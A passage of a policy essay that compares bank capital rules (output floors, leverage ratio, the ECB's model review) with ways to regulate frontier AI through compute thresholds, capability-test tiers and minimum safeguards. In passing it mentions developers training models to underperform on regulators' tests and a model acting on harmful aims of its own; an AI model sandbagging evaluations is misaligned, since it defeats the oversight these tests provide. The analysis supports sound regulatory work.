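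A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a charge that would apply only after a disaster. If one developer couldn't pay for a catastrophe, the others would cover the rest in proportion to their riskiness, which a formula could estimate from figures such as computing power and AI revenue. American deposit insurance sets banks' contributions in a similar way. Computing power and revenue are easy to check, but they mostly measure size. A developer could strengthen its safeguards without reducing its share unless the formula also gave credit for them. Someone would then have to assess the safeguards.

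*Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) suggests that regulators could require proportional investment in safety research, modeled on bank capital requirements. This would fund the research before any harm occurs. But capital absorbs losses even if the bank raised it carelessly, whereas research may find nothing or may come too late for the model that made it necessary. A developer could also count work it would have done anyway toward the requirement. If the required amount depended on the developer's own risk estimate, the developer, like a bank, would have a reason to lower that estimate.

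### Buffers that money can't provide

Capital can cover a bank's loan losses, but money can't undo some of the harms AI could cause, such as a pandemic. A buffer for AI therefore has to limit the damage while the developer's risk estimate may still be wrong, using measures such as time, testing, restricted access, monitoring and slower scaling. Developers already use most of these in staged releases, in which a model reaches more people or gains more freedom step by step. In 2019, for example, OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, partly to see whether people misused the smaller versions.

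The European Code gives staged access as an example of a safeguard. A developer might at first admit only vetted users and withhold the downloadable parameters, then add users as monitoring results come in. Suppose a fault causes one visible incident in every 100,000 conversations, and a thousand early users each have ten conversations a day. The chance of at least one incident within 30 days is 95%. With 100 million users, the same fault would cause about 10,000 incidents a day.

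The same trial would have only a 3% chance of revealing a fault that appears once in 10 million conversations. It would reveal even less about deliberate misuse, because vetted users are the least likely to build a weapon. Restricting access still keeps the model away from most people who would misuse it. It protects much less against a model that acts on harmful aims of its own, since the developer's staff may give the model more access to important systems than any customer would.

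Time and testing are already in use too. Weeks of internal use before a release, as with Mythos Preview, give a developer time to find faults. The European Code requires a full assessment before a model goes on the market. After release, its signatories must monitor the model and give independent evaluators access to it, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless it is similar to or safer than a model already shown to be safe enough.

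Monitoring can fail without anyone noticing, as Anthropic's biological-weapons filters did, whereas missing capital would normally show up in a bank's accounts. The same $15 million of capital can also cover a bad loan, a fraud or a trading loss, but a biological-weapons filter does nothing against sabotage. A developer therefore can't make up for weakness in one area with extra protection in another.

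Slower scaling is the least developed of these buffers. Mehta's scheme would stop a developer from adding users or tools to a model that failed its tests. Anthropic's pause, announced in November, covers the general release of new advanced models, so the company can still train stronger ones and use them internally. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July centres on a safety roadmap and risk reports. It has no formula comparable to the one for banks that would convert a worse rating into a delay of a set number of weeks or a set limit on growth.

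A regulator could require, say, two more weeks of restricted access for each step up in estimated risk. Delay costs a developer money, so this would work much like a capital charge. A developer that understated its risk by one step would save two weeks, so the regulator would have to watch for small understatements in every assessment, as bank supervisors do.

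## Compute thresholds and default capability tiers

Any rule that bases delays or safeguards on estimated risk needs an estimate, and the regulator may not trust the developer's. A bank supervisor who doesn't trust a bank's model can refuse it without closing the bank, because the bank can keep using the standardised approach. The standard risk weights in that approach give every bank a capital requirement, even before it has built a model or a track record.

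A default like this can't rely on trust in the firm, so outsiders must be able to observe its inputs, and the firm must not be able to change them easily without also changing the risk. The inputs must also rank firms roughly by risk. The default should be a little too strict, so that a firm with good evidence benefits from producing it. The standard weights in the German study were stricter than the formula, but only slightly.

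### The thresholds in force

Most laws on frontier AI set thresholds using training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, ten thousand chips would need about five weeks to reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations and about a year to reach the American threshold of 10²⁶.

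| Law | Trigger | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | About 10²³ operations, for models that generate language, images or video | Keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | Also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
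| California, New York and Illinois | More than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model, report critical safety incidents |
| California, New York and Illinois | More than 10²⁶ operations and over $500 million in annual revenue | Also publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments; in Illinois, undergo yearly audits from 2028 |

The 10²⁵ threshold creates a rebuttable presumption. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may then argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute if it is as capable as the most advanced ones. The developer's duties continue while the Commission considers the developer's arguments, according to *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025). Similarly,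 a bank must use the standard risk weights until its internal model is approved.

New York originally defined large developers as those that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that an amendment replaced this test with California's revenue test. Revenue shows which developers can afford the paperwork, but it is a poor measure of danger. A well-funded start-up with nothing to sell yet could train the most capable model in the world and have only the lighter duties.

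### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler make the best case for compute thresholds. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, while test results come only later. A cloud company that rents out the chips can confirm the estimate without learning how the model works, though this helps less when the developer owns its data centres. Compute is also hard to manipulate, because a developer that uses less of it with the same methods generally gets a worse model. Training cost rises with compute. At 2024 prices, 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million and 10²⁶ about $70 million, so a high threshold exempts most small companies and universities.

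Someone still has to identify the developers a law covers. Kwon and Casper point out that New York has a registration system for this, but California does not.

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) calls the current thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". No government has justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over some other number, and small models keep overtaking large ones. In one of Hooker's examples, Llama-3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters.

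That example is weaker evidence against compute thresholds than it seems, because parameters measure a model's size, not how much training it had. Llama-3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion word fragments and Falcon on 3.5 trillion. Falcon has about 22 times as many parameters, but by the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per fragment, it took only about five times as much compute. Still, Falcon used more compute and is the worse model, which is a problem for a measure meant to rank models by risk.

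Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure of risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's errors in predicting text, fewer errors tend to mean greater abilities, and greater abilities tend to mean more risk, but each of these links is loose. They conclude that crude measures should trigger light duties, such as notification and testing, and that better measures should determine which safeguards a model needs. Compute could also trigger a few precautions, provided the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that a company wrongly included in a registration scheme mostly faces some extra paperwork.

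This answers much of Hooker's criticism when compute is used as a first filter. A default is harder to set, because it must also determine which safeguards apply when nobody trusts the developer's assessment. If that depended on compute alone, some developers would pay for safeguards they didn't need, and some dangerous models would have none.

### Why the link has weakened

Models now do much of their computation after training, by reasoning at length before they answer. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in the compute used to answer improves performance about as much as a fivefold (10^0.7) increase in training compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations and given 10,000 times the usual compute per answer would then perform like one trained with 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4), or about 10²⁷, operations. Its training compute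 would still be a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the American one.

The rule fails where extra reasoning stops helping, as Ord acknowledges. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) found such a plateau in an ordinary 70-billion-parameter model, which, even with a search budget of 256, could not match a version trained to reason. So renting more computers will not make every model dangerous. But the training that removes the plateau can take little compute. The version trained to reason had learned from the outputs of a stronger model, a technique called distillation.

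Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Distillation can also produce a model of comparable ability with far less compute. When a developer distils or compresses a model, the European guidelines count the original model's compute, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge. New York's first text covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million to train, but California's did not, according to the legal news site JD Supra. New York's amended definition uses the 10²⁶ figure, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Counting the original model's compute makes sense when one company owns both models, but a developer that distils a rival's model may not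 know how much compute the rival used.

The choice of which compute to count can matter as much as the threshold itself. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, because later stages usually added about 1% to its compute, and 14% in the largest case they knew of for a general model. That was reasonable in 2024, but it is much less reasonable if developers put a large share of their compute into later stages, which Ord considers likely to be worthwhile. The European rules count those stages, along with the compute used to generate training text, and allow an error of 30% in the total.

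Training methods also improve, which is a reason to lower the threshold. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need only 10²⁵ in a little over two years. But more models cross any fixed threshold every year, which is a reason to raise it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects 165 models above 10²⁵ and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany have pushed for a higher European threshold to spare local firms. By April 2026 the Commission had not committed to any change, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

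Hooker would replace the fixed compute threshold with a percentile of each year's models and combine compute with other measures in an index. A percentile keeps the regulator's workload manageable, but it only ranks models against each other. If every model became twice as dangerous, the same share would still fall below the threshold. An index that averages its parts could give a low risk score to a model that is excellent at hacking but poor at everything else.

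### Tiers based on test results

Test results are closer than compute to what a regulator cares about. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute thresholds and capability thresholds serve different purposes and can't replace each other. Compute thresholds can identify the models that need scrutiny, and capability thresholds can determine when a model needs more safeguards.

Developers already sort models this way. In the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates a model "High" for biological and chemical risk if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. A model is "Critical" if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new weapon, or could carry out the whole process by itself. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. The "critical capability levels"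 in Google DeepMind's framework work similarly, and Anthropic's risk reports also separate known weapons from new ones.

These levels describe effects in the world, so someone has to judge whether a model's help is "meaningful", and at present the developer does. To set a default that doesn't depend on the developer's judgment, a regulator would have to define each level by a score on a specified test instead.

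Even the score depends on how much effort the tester makes. If a model has a 5% chance of completing any task in a hacking test on each attempt, the attempts are independent, and the tester counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, then allowing more attempts raises the expected score.

| Attempts per task | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 14 | 51% |
| 100 | 99% |

If the next tier begins at 50%, the model stays below it with ten attempts and crosses it with fourteen. A developer could therefore stop at ten and report the lower tier without falsifying any results. The score also depends on the wording of the prompts, the tools the model may use, and whether the tester first fine-tunes it for the task. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that changes made after the main training run can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. *Test-Time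 Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), which draws on 1.4 million sampled attempts, concludes that scores are difficult to compare across studies unless researchers report how they ran the model.

A regulator could set the number of attempts, the tools and the time allowed in a capability test, and require developers to test a version of the model without safeguards. The scores would then be comparable, but a developer that knows the test can train a model to do badly on it while keeping the underlying ability. The regulator would have to keep replacing the tasks, which it would need to do anyway as models improve. Capability scores rank models better than compute does, but they are easier to manipulate. A regulator could get some of the benefit of each by using compute to decide which models must be tested and the test scores to decide which safeguards apply.

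### A worked default schedule

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed standard protocols that would link a model's assessed risk to how its developer may release it, ranging from unrestricted release, through release with safeguards, to no release. A default schedule could use the same range but assign models by observable features. The tiers and numbers here are invented.

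| Tier | What puts a model there | Default obligations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Too little compute for Tier 1 | None beyond ordinary law |
| 1 | 10²⁵ operations, or 10²⁴ if the developer trained the model to reason at length | Register the model, run the regulator's tests, report incidents |
| 2 | A Tier 1 model that scores 25% or more on any test, or has not taken one | Also keep the parameters private, filter and monitor for misuse, and limit access for the first four weeks |
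| 3 | A Tier 1 model that scores 60% or more on any test | Also admit only vetted users, protect the model against theft by governments, and require human approval before it changes the company's own systems |

The lower threshold for reasoning models adapts a suggestion by Ord. The highest score determines the tier, so a low score for biology can't offset a high one for hacking. A missing test puts a model in Tier 2, which gives the developer a reason to run the test.

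The main training run of Lark, a hypothetical compact reasoning model, took 6 × 10²³ operations. Generating some of its training text took 2 × 10²³, and later training took 1 × 10²³. The total is 9 × 10²³, just under the threshold for reasoning models. Adding the schedule's 30% margin for error brings the figure to 1.17 × 10²⁴, which puts Lark in Tier 1. If the regulator had counted only the main run, Lark would have stayed in Tier 0 even with the margin. Lark's compute is far below the 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ thresholds in current laws.

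The regulator has tests for biological weapons, hacking and automated AI research. Lark's developer has run only the last two, so Lark starts in Tier 2. The developer then runs the biology test, and Lark scores 10%. It scores 15% on AI research. On hacking, Lark scored 5% in the developer's own trial, which allowed one attempt per task. That score would move Lark to Tier 1, but the regulator's protocol allows ten attempts, and Lark then scores 40%, so it stays in Tier 2.

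With a hundred attempts, Lark would be in Tier 3. There is a good argument for allowing more attempts in the hacking test, because if an attempt costs $2, a criminal could make a hundred for $200 and would know at once which one had worked. In biology, someone with a hundred candidate recipes may need months in a laboratory to find out whether any of them works, so fewer attempts might be realistic. The regulator has to choose how many attempts each test allows, but it does so once for all developers.

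Lark's developer must therefore keep the parameters private, filter and monitor for misuse, and limit access for four weeks. If the developer thinks these requirements are too strict, it can submit its own assessment. An approved assessment might lower the default tier, but not below a floor. Tier 2 applies in the meantime.

The schedule would burden small developers. Training with 10²⁴ operations would have cost only about $700,000 at 2024 prices, so universities and small companies would fall into Tier 1, and those that couldn't run the tests would go straight to Tier 2. The regulator would have to either provide cheap, quick tests or raise the threshold and accept that it would miss models like Lark.

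### A duty to assess without a default

Current laws supply the first part of such a schedule but not most of the rest. When a developer crosses a threshold, the law mostly requires it to assess its own risks and describe its safeguards. It doesn't specify which filters, access limits or level of security apply until a regulator accepts that assessment. The European duties to reduce risk and secure the model come closest, but they let the developer decide what is adequate. The Illinois audits will check whether a developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements for its framework, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. An auditor could find full compliance without deciding which safeguards the model needs.

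A European developer that successfully contests the 10²⁵ FLOP presumption is exempt from all the systemic-risk duties, whereas a bank that gets its internal model approved must still meet a capital requirement.

The gap matters most when a regulator rejects an assessment. Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. But the Commission has no standard set of safeguards to apply while the developer redoes the assessment. It would have to either work out measures for that model or keep it off the market, probably against the developer's objections and with less information than the developer has. A regulator in that position has a reason to accept a doubtful assessment.

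## Floors and simple backstops

A default is useful even after a regulator has accepted a firm's own assessment, because it can limit how far that assessment lowers the firm's obligations. For banks, the output floor limits how far a model's result can fall below the one produced by the standard risk weights, and the leverage ratio sets a minimum that does not use risk estimates. The supervisor can apply both without finding out what is wrong with the model.

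### The output floor

A bank's risk-weighted assets must be at least 72.5% of what the standardised approach would give. If a bank has $100 million of risk-weighted assets under the standardised approach but only $55 million under its own models, the floor raises its figure to $72.5 million. With a capital requirement of 8%, the bank then needs $5.8 million of capital, compared with $4.4 million under its models alone and $8 million under the standardised approach.

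| Modelled risk-weighted assets | After the floor | Capital at 8% | Capital saved by modelling another $5m less |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90m | $90m | $7.2m | $0.4m |
| $80m | $80m | $6.4m | $0.4m |
| $75m | $75m | $6.0m | $0.2m |
| $55m | $72.5m | $5.8m | None |
| $40m | $72.5m | $5.8m | None |

When a bank's modelled capital requirement is below the floor, the bank saves no capital by understating its risk, but it also saves none by measuring risk better or making safer loans. If this bank lends another $100 to a company with a standard weight of 100%, it needs $5.80 more capital whether its model gives the loan a weight of 20% or 150%. Riskier loans pay more interest, so the bank again has an incentive to favor them, which internal models were meant to remove.

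The floor applies to a bank's total risk-weighted assets, not to each kind of risk. In *Do not blame Basel*, Arnal and Lannoo (2026) work through the Basel Committee's example of a bank with risk-weighted assets of 76 under its models and 140 under the standardised approach. The floor is 101.5, but the total would be 104.8 if lending, trading and operational risk each had a separate floor. The single floor is lower because this bank already uses the full standardised figure for operational risk, which leaves room for lower figures elsewhere.

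A floor at this level stops only large understatements of risk. In the German study, the average risk weight was 49% for loans under internal models and 61.6% for loans not yet approved for internal models, which were still under the standardised approach. If the standardised weights were similar for both groups, the modelled weights were about 80% of the standardised ones, so the floor would not have applied. Yet those banks had predicted only about two-thirds of the defaults that followed.

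### The leverage ratio

The standard weights can be wrong too. The leverage ratio guards against that by dividing capital by total exposure, so a dollar of government bonds counts as much as a dollar lent to a struggling company. The Basel minimum is 3%. The ratio counts only higher-quality capital, though the following figures don't reflect this restriction.

The bank in the opening example has $1,000 million of assets, so it needs at least $30 million of capital under the leverage ratio. If it estimates its company borrowers' probability of default at 0.25%, its model requires only $21.8 million, and the output floor raises that to $29 million. The bank must therefore hold the $30 million required by the leverage ratio. The leverage ratio sets the requirement whenever a bank's average risk weight is below 37.5% (3% divided by 8%).

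The usual objection to a flat rule is that it pushes banks toward risk. A bank at its leverage limit needs three cents of capital for each dollar of assets, however safe, so it can raise its return by selling safe bonds and making riskier loans. In November 2025, American regulators relaxed their version of the rule for the largest banks, with the stated aim of making the market for US government bonds more resilient. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr objected that the change cut capital requirements at those banks' subsidiaries by $219 billion and weakened the leverage ratio as a backstop (Federal Reserve, 2025).

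A risk-weighted requirement alongside the leverage ratio limits the push toward risk. With $30 million of capital, the bank in the example can have at most $375 million of risk-weighted assets. Jonathan Acosta-Smith, Michael Grill and Jan Hannes Lang, economists at the European Central Bank and the Bank of England, studied European banks in *The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability* (2017). They found that banks constrained by the leverage ratio took slightly more risk, but the extra capital more than offset it.

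### Simple measures and the banks that failed

The 2008 crisis made it possible to test whether crude measures of bank capital lose too much information. *The dog and the frisbee*, a 2012 speech by Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England, compared the capital of about 100 large banks worldwide at the end of 2006 with whether they later failed. The leverage ratio, the cruder measure, had a statistically significant relationship with failure, but the risk-weighted ratio did not.

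David Aikman and colleagues examined the question more fully in *Taking uncertainty seriously* (2014), using a sample of 116 banks in 25 countries, nearly all the banks with more than $100 billion of assets at the end of 2006. The leverage ratio again separated failures from survivors better than the risk-weighted ratio did. They also built a short series of yes-or-no questions, starting with whether a bank's leverage ratio was below 4.1%. The questions picked out 82% of the banks that failed but also flagged about half of the survivors. A supervisor could use a test like that to decide which banks to inspect, but not which to close.

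Haldane and Madouros argue that a complicated rule needs a lot of data because it has many numbers to estimate, and those estimates can reflect accidents of the past rather than lasting patterns. In investing, for example, the economist Victor DeMiguel and colleagues calculated in 2009 that the standard formula for the best mix of 25 assets needs about 3,000 months of data before it beats dividing the money equally.

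These results come from a single crisis and a few dozen failures. Most countries also had no legal minimum for the leverage ratio in 2006, so most banks had little reason to make theirs look good. A measure that predicts failure well while nobody is trying to influence it may do worse once it becomes a rule. Mariathasan and Merrouche also found the risk-weighted ratio more informative when the risk of a crisis was low. The evidence supports keeping a simple measure alongside the complex one, but it doesn't show that regulators should use only the simple one.

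### American and European changes

American representatives insisted on a floor under banks' models in the 2017 negotiations, according to *Europe's next chore*, a Risk.net article. On 19 March 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US agencies proposed rules without this floor. *Bank Regulatory Capital* (2026), by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, explains that the rules would also stop the largest banks from using internal models for lending and operational risk. Banks could still use models for trading, with approval for each trading desk.

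Arnal and Lannoo point out that this differs from keeping the models and removing the floor. A floor has little effect on a bank whose lending requirements come almost entirely from standard weights. The exception is trading, where the proposal would in some cases cap the modelled figure at the standardised one, as Barr complained in a dissent published by the Federal Reserve (2026). A bank could then benefit from a low modelled figure without facing the consequences of a high one.

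Lending would also keep some self-assessment. If a bank's own rating system classed a company as investment grade, the loan would get a weight of 65%, compared with 100% under the current standardised approach. The bank would still have a reason to rate companies near the boundary generously, but no estimate of risk could take the weight below 65%.

American law has had a floor since 2010, when the Collins Amendment required that large banks' capital requirements be no lower than those that apply to banks generally. The proposed calculation would sometimes give lower requirements than the standardised approach for smaller banks. But the proposal would let any bank choose the new calculation, and Sullivan & Cromwell think the agencies did this partly so that the new calculation would count as generally applicable. Doing so would leave the statutory floor in place but change what it is measured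 against.

The agencies estimate that requirements for the largest banks would fall by about 4.8%, counting related changes to stress tests and to the surcharge on the biggest banks. The new calculation alone would raise them by 1.4%. The rules were not yet final on 1 December, when Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that the central bank should finalise them that month (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman: Fed set to finalize 'Basel' bank capital rules by end of year*).

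The European Union has already put the floor into law, starting at 55% in 2026 and rising in steps to 72.5% in 2030. The full floor would increase banks' risk-weighted assets by about €500 billion, or 8% on average, by 2033, according to *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor* (Walker, 2025).

A temporary exception lets banks' own estimates affect the floor. Until the end of 2032, when calculating its standardised figure, a bank may give a 65% weight to some companies without a credit rating if it estimates their probability of default at no more than 0.5%. If all the company loans in the opening example qualify, the bank's standardised risk-weighted assets fall from $500 million to about $343 million, and the full floor falls from $363 million to $248 million. A bank that estimates a 0.25% probability of default has $273 million of modelled risk-weighted assets, so the floor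 no longer affects it and its risk-weighted requirement returns to $21.8 million. The leverage ratio, which uses none of the bank's estimates, still requires $30 million.

European officials are now arguing about whether to make changes to the output floor permanent. Making the temporary relief permanent would reduce requirements the most by 2033 of the options compared in *Rewriting the output floor* (Walker, 2026). France's bank regulator wants permanent changes, while supervisors in Finland and the Netherlands are resisting them (Wilkes, 2026, *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU's output floor*). A senior French official argues that reviews and repairs of banks' models have already dealt with the variation in risk weights (Alexander, 2026, *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms*). But Arnal and Lannoo had pointed out in June that material variation remained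 even after the European Central Bank's largest review, and that the full rules would leave only a small capital shortfall across the sector.

In July, the Commission promised "clear proposals" on the floor in *Competitiveness of the Banking Sector and the Single Market in Banking* (2026). Berrigan (2026), the official in charge of financial services, expects to deliver the legislative proposals in the first quarter of 2027.

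### Minimum safeguards for AI

For AI, the closest equivalent of the output floor is a limit on how many tiers a developer's assessment can lower a model below its default. But a limit of one tier still lets a Tier 2 model drop to Tier 1, where the schedule in the last section requires only registration, testing and incident reports. So a regulator would also need some safeguards that no assessment can remove.

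The best candidates for these minimums are safeguards that would still help if the assessment were wrong and that outsiders can check. One is protecting a model's parameters against theft, because nobody can recall stolen parameters. Others are keeping logs of what the model does inside the company and being able to withdraw it within hours. Regulators could also require developers to prove every day that their filters are working. A harmless test request, sent automatically through each channel that people use, would probably have revealed Anthropic's missing biological-weapons filters within a day or two instead of eleven months. Unlike the output floor, which applies to a bank's total, these minimums should apply to each danger separately, because strong protection against one danger doesn't make up for weak protection against another.

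Heron, a hypothetical model, scores 70% on the regulator's biology test, 30% on hacking and 20% on AI research. The biology score puts it in Tier 3, which restricts access to vetted users. Tier 3 safeguards would cost its developer $900 million a year, mostly in lost sales, compared with $300 million for Tier 2 and $50 million for Tier 1. The developer submits an assessment arguing that the test rewards textbook knowledge. In its own laboratory trial, beginners with Heron did no better than beginners with a search engine. The developer concludes that Tier 1 is enough, and the regulator finds the evidence persuasive.

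| Rule | Heron's tier | Yearly cost | Saving from the assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default only | 3 | $900m | None |
| Assessment with no limit | 1 | $50m | $850m |
| Assessment can lower the model by one tier | 2 | $300m | $600m |

Under the limit, the developer can open Heron to the public after four weeks of restricted access, but must keep the parameters private and continue filtering and monitoring for misuse. It gains nothing by claiming Tier 1 instead of Tier 2. It also has no financial reason to pay for a second trial that might show Heron belongs in Tier 1, even though the result would be useful. If Heron actually belongs in Tier 3, a misleading case for Tier 2 is still worth $600 million a year to the developer. The limit removes the last $250 million of the incentive to mislead, and the regulator has to address the rest by checking the evidence.

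Lark, the compact model from the last section, shows why the fixed safeguards matter. It scored 40% on hacking, so its default is Tier 2, and a successful assessment would move it to Tier 1. Its developer could then publish the parameters, and nobody could undo that if the assessment proved wrong. To prevent this, the regulator could require developers to keep the parameters private for every model that scores at least 25% on hacking, whatever its final tier.

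The developer should also have to publish the default tier next to its own assessment. Heron's entry would show a default of tier 3, a developer's assessment of tier 1 and an applied tier of 2. Basel's disclosure rules similarly make banks that use models publish their standardised figures. A gap can reflect good evidence as easily as wishful thinking. But a developer that rated every model two tiers below the default, when its rivals rarely did, would deserve a closer look.

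A regulator could add a backstop that, like the leverage ratio, doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of risk. For example, every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations might have to spend four weeks with restricted access, whatever its test scores. A developer that had trained a model to do badly on the tests would still face the delay. But the delay would give developers no reason to build safer models, because it would be the same for safe and dangerous ones. The bank evidence also only weakly supports such a rule, because a bank's total exposure is a rough measure of how much it could lose, while training compute has no such direct connection to how much harm a model could do.

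### Choosing the minimum

The 72.5% floor was a compromise among governments whose banks relied on models to very different degrees, not the result of a calculation. In 2016 the Basel Committee was considering anything between 60% and 90%. AI regulators would have even less evidence, so their minimums would also come partly from bargaining.

A legislature has the clearest authority to decide which protections the public is owed, but changing a law can take years, and AI models change in months. The legislature could name the kinds of safeguard that no assessment can remove and leave the details to a technical agency. The agency could tighten the details quickly but would have to publish its reasons and wait before loosening them. The legislature should also specify in law what the minimum is measured against. Otherwise the agency could weaken the minimum without changing its wording, by lowering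 the default it is measured against, much as the American proposal would do with the Collins Amendment.

Countries would also have to consider each other's rules. Barr fears that weaker American bank rules could set off a "race to the bottom" (Banking Dive), and Europe is already debating its own floor partly in response. An AI developer can serve customers abroad from wherever its computers are, so a minimum works best if it applies to every model offered in a country, including those foreign developers host elsewhere. That still wouldn't cover models a foreign developer uses only internally.

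Suppose a fixed safeguard costs $200 million a year per model and applies to ten models, or $2 billion in all. It is worth the money if it lowers the yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by at least 0.02 percentage points. If the threshold covered a hundred models, 90 of them harmless, the cost would be $20 billion and the safeguard would have to lower the chance by at least 0.2 points. Nobody can measure changes that small, so the case is strongest for safeguards that are cheap or that apply to few models. A rule requiring developers to keep parameters private would also stop universities and small companies from studying and adapting models that may be harmless.

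A minimum that is too low can also do harm, since developers may treat meeting it as proof that they have done enough. And a mistake in a common rule affects every firm at once, unlike a mistake in one firm's model. European rules let banks hold Greek government bonds without holding any capital against them, and banks in several countries held large amounts when Greece restructured its debt in 2012. If an AI regulator required every developer to use the same filter, one way around it would work on every model. The regulator could reduce that danger by specifying what a filter must stop, letting developers build their own, and testing each one.

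## The work of checking a self-assessment

Floors limit how much a firm can gain from a wrong assessment. Between the floor and the default, the firm's obligations still depend on its own conclusions, so someone has to check them. Heron's developer saves $600 million a year if the regulator accepts its laboratory trial. To check the trial's finding that beginners did no better with the model, the regulator needs people who can judge the trial's design, question the staff who ran it and perhaps repeat part of it. Bank supervisors have done similar work on internal models since the 1990s but have rarely had enough people for it.

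### Builders, validators, auditors and inspectors

Four groups work on a bank's model, and the bank employs three of them. The builders collect records of past loans, choose which facts about a borrower to use to predict default, and set the estimates to match default rates over many years.

Validators are employees who did not build the model. They compare predicted defaults with actual ones, test whether the model ranks borrowers correctly, and check whether its results stay stable as the borrowers change. They also review overrides, where a loan officer replaced the model's rating with a personal judgment. If German loan officers had inflated borrowers' ratings through overrides, validators could have seen the pattern, but they could not have detected an officer leaving out a bad impression, because the omission would have left no record.

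Internal auditors check whether the builders and validators did their jobs, and report to the bank's board. The supervisor's inspectors come last and are the only group that works for the public.

Validators, auditors and inspectors add much more protection if they miss different errors. Suppose each catches 60% of serious errors. If their chances of catching an error are independent, about 6% of these errors get past all three. If they all rely on the same faulty data and miss the same errors, 40% do.

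### The European Central Bank's review

The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area. From 2016 to 2021 it reviewed the models that these banks use to set their capital. The review was the largest project its supervisors had undertaken up to that time. The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) reports the results.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Banks | 65 |
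| Investigations at banks' premises | 200 |
| Faults found | More than 5,800, about 30% of them severe |
| Binding decisions | 253, of which 74% restricted or adjusted the use of a model |
| Increase in risk-weighted assets | About €275 billion, or 12% for the models inspected |

That is about 29 faults per investigation, in models that banks' own validators and auditors had already had the chance to examine. Some arose largely because national supervisors had previously interpreted the rules differently or given little guidance. The ECB concluded that banks could generally keep using their models. At a capital requirement of 8%, the extra €275 billion of risk-weighted assets meant banks needed about €22 billion more capital.

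The increase doesn't prove that the banks had been biased. The ECB immediately corrected faults that made a bank's capital too low, but it had no similar reason to hurry when a fault made capital too high. The increase also doesn't show that the corrected models are accurate, since the inspectors mainly checked whether the models followed the rules. Arnal and Lannoo noted that material differences between banks remained afterwards.

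Severe faults were most common where banks had few losses to learn from. Inspectors found at least one severe fault in the estimates of default or loss in 96% of the investigations of loans to larger companies, banks and similar borrowers. For loans to households and small businesses, where defaults are plentiful, they found a severe fault in the default estimates in 67% of investigations and in the loss estimates in 95%.

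The review also looked at how the 55 banks it covered checked their own lending models. At some banks, the validators weren't properly independent of the model builders, and validators often lacked adequate tests. Some internal audit departments had too few people with the necessary skills. A supervisor therefore can't assume that a firm has checked its model well just because it has validators and auditors.

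This work strained the ECB. GlobalCapital's *TRIM*, a column named after the review's acronym, reported that the review would take 15% of the 2017 supervision budget. The ECB already had too few inspectors to handle banks' requests to approve new models and changes, and the faults found in the review led to more requests. It borrowed inspectors from other work and relied heavily on consultants. Because consulting firms also sell services to banks, their contracts required them to keep the inspection teams separate from their other staff and to wait before taking related work.

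*On-site & Internal Model Inspections* (Machado, 2025) lists 100 model investigations for 2022, 83 for 2023 and 78 for 2024. National authorities supply 85% to 90% of the inspectors. The ECB has been trying to speed up all its inspections. The average time from the opening meeting to the final report fell from 33 weeks in 2025 to 29 in 2026, according to *More risk-focused and effective on-site investigations* (Mercier, Ripoll Sánchez and Kostribova, 2026). Inspectors typically spend 4 to 16 of those weeks at the bank. After the review of models, banks had deadlines of 12 to 18 months for more than 40% of the required repairs, and longer deadlines for about a third.

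A 29-week inspection is too slow for AI developers. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 about ten weeks apart. At that pace, it would release two successors to Mythos 5.1 before an inspection of that model finished.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

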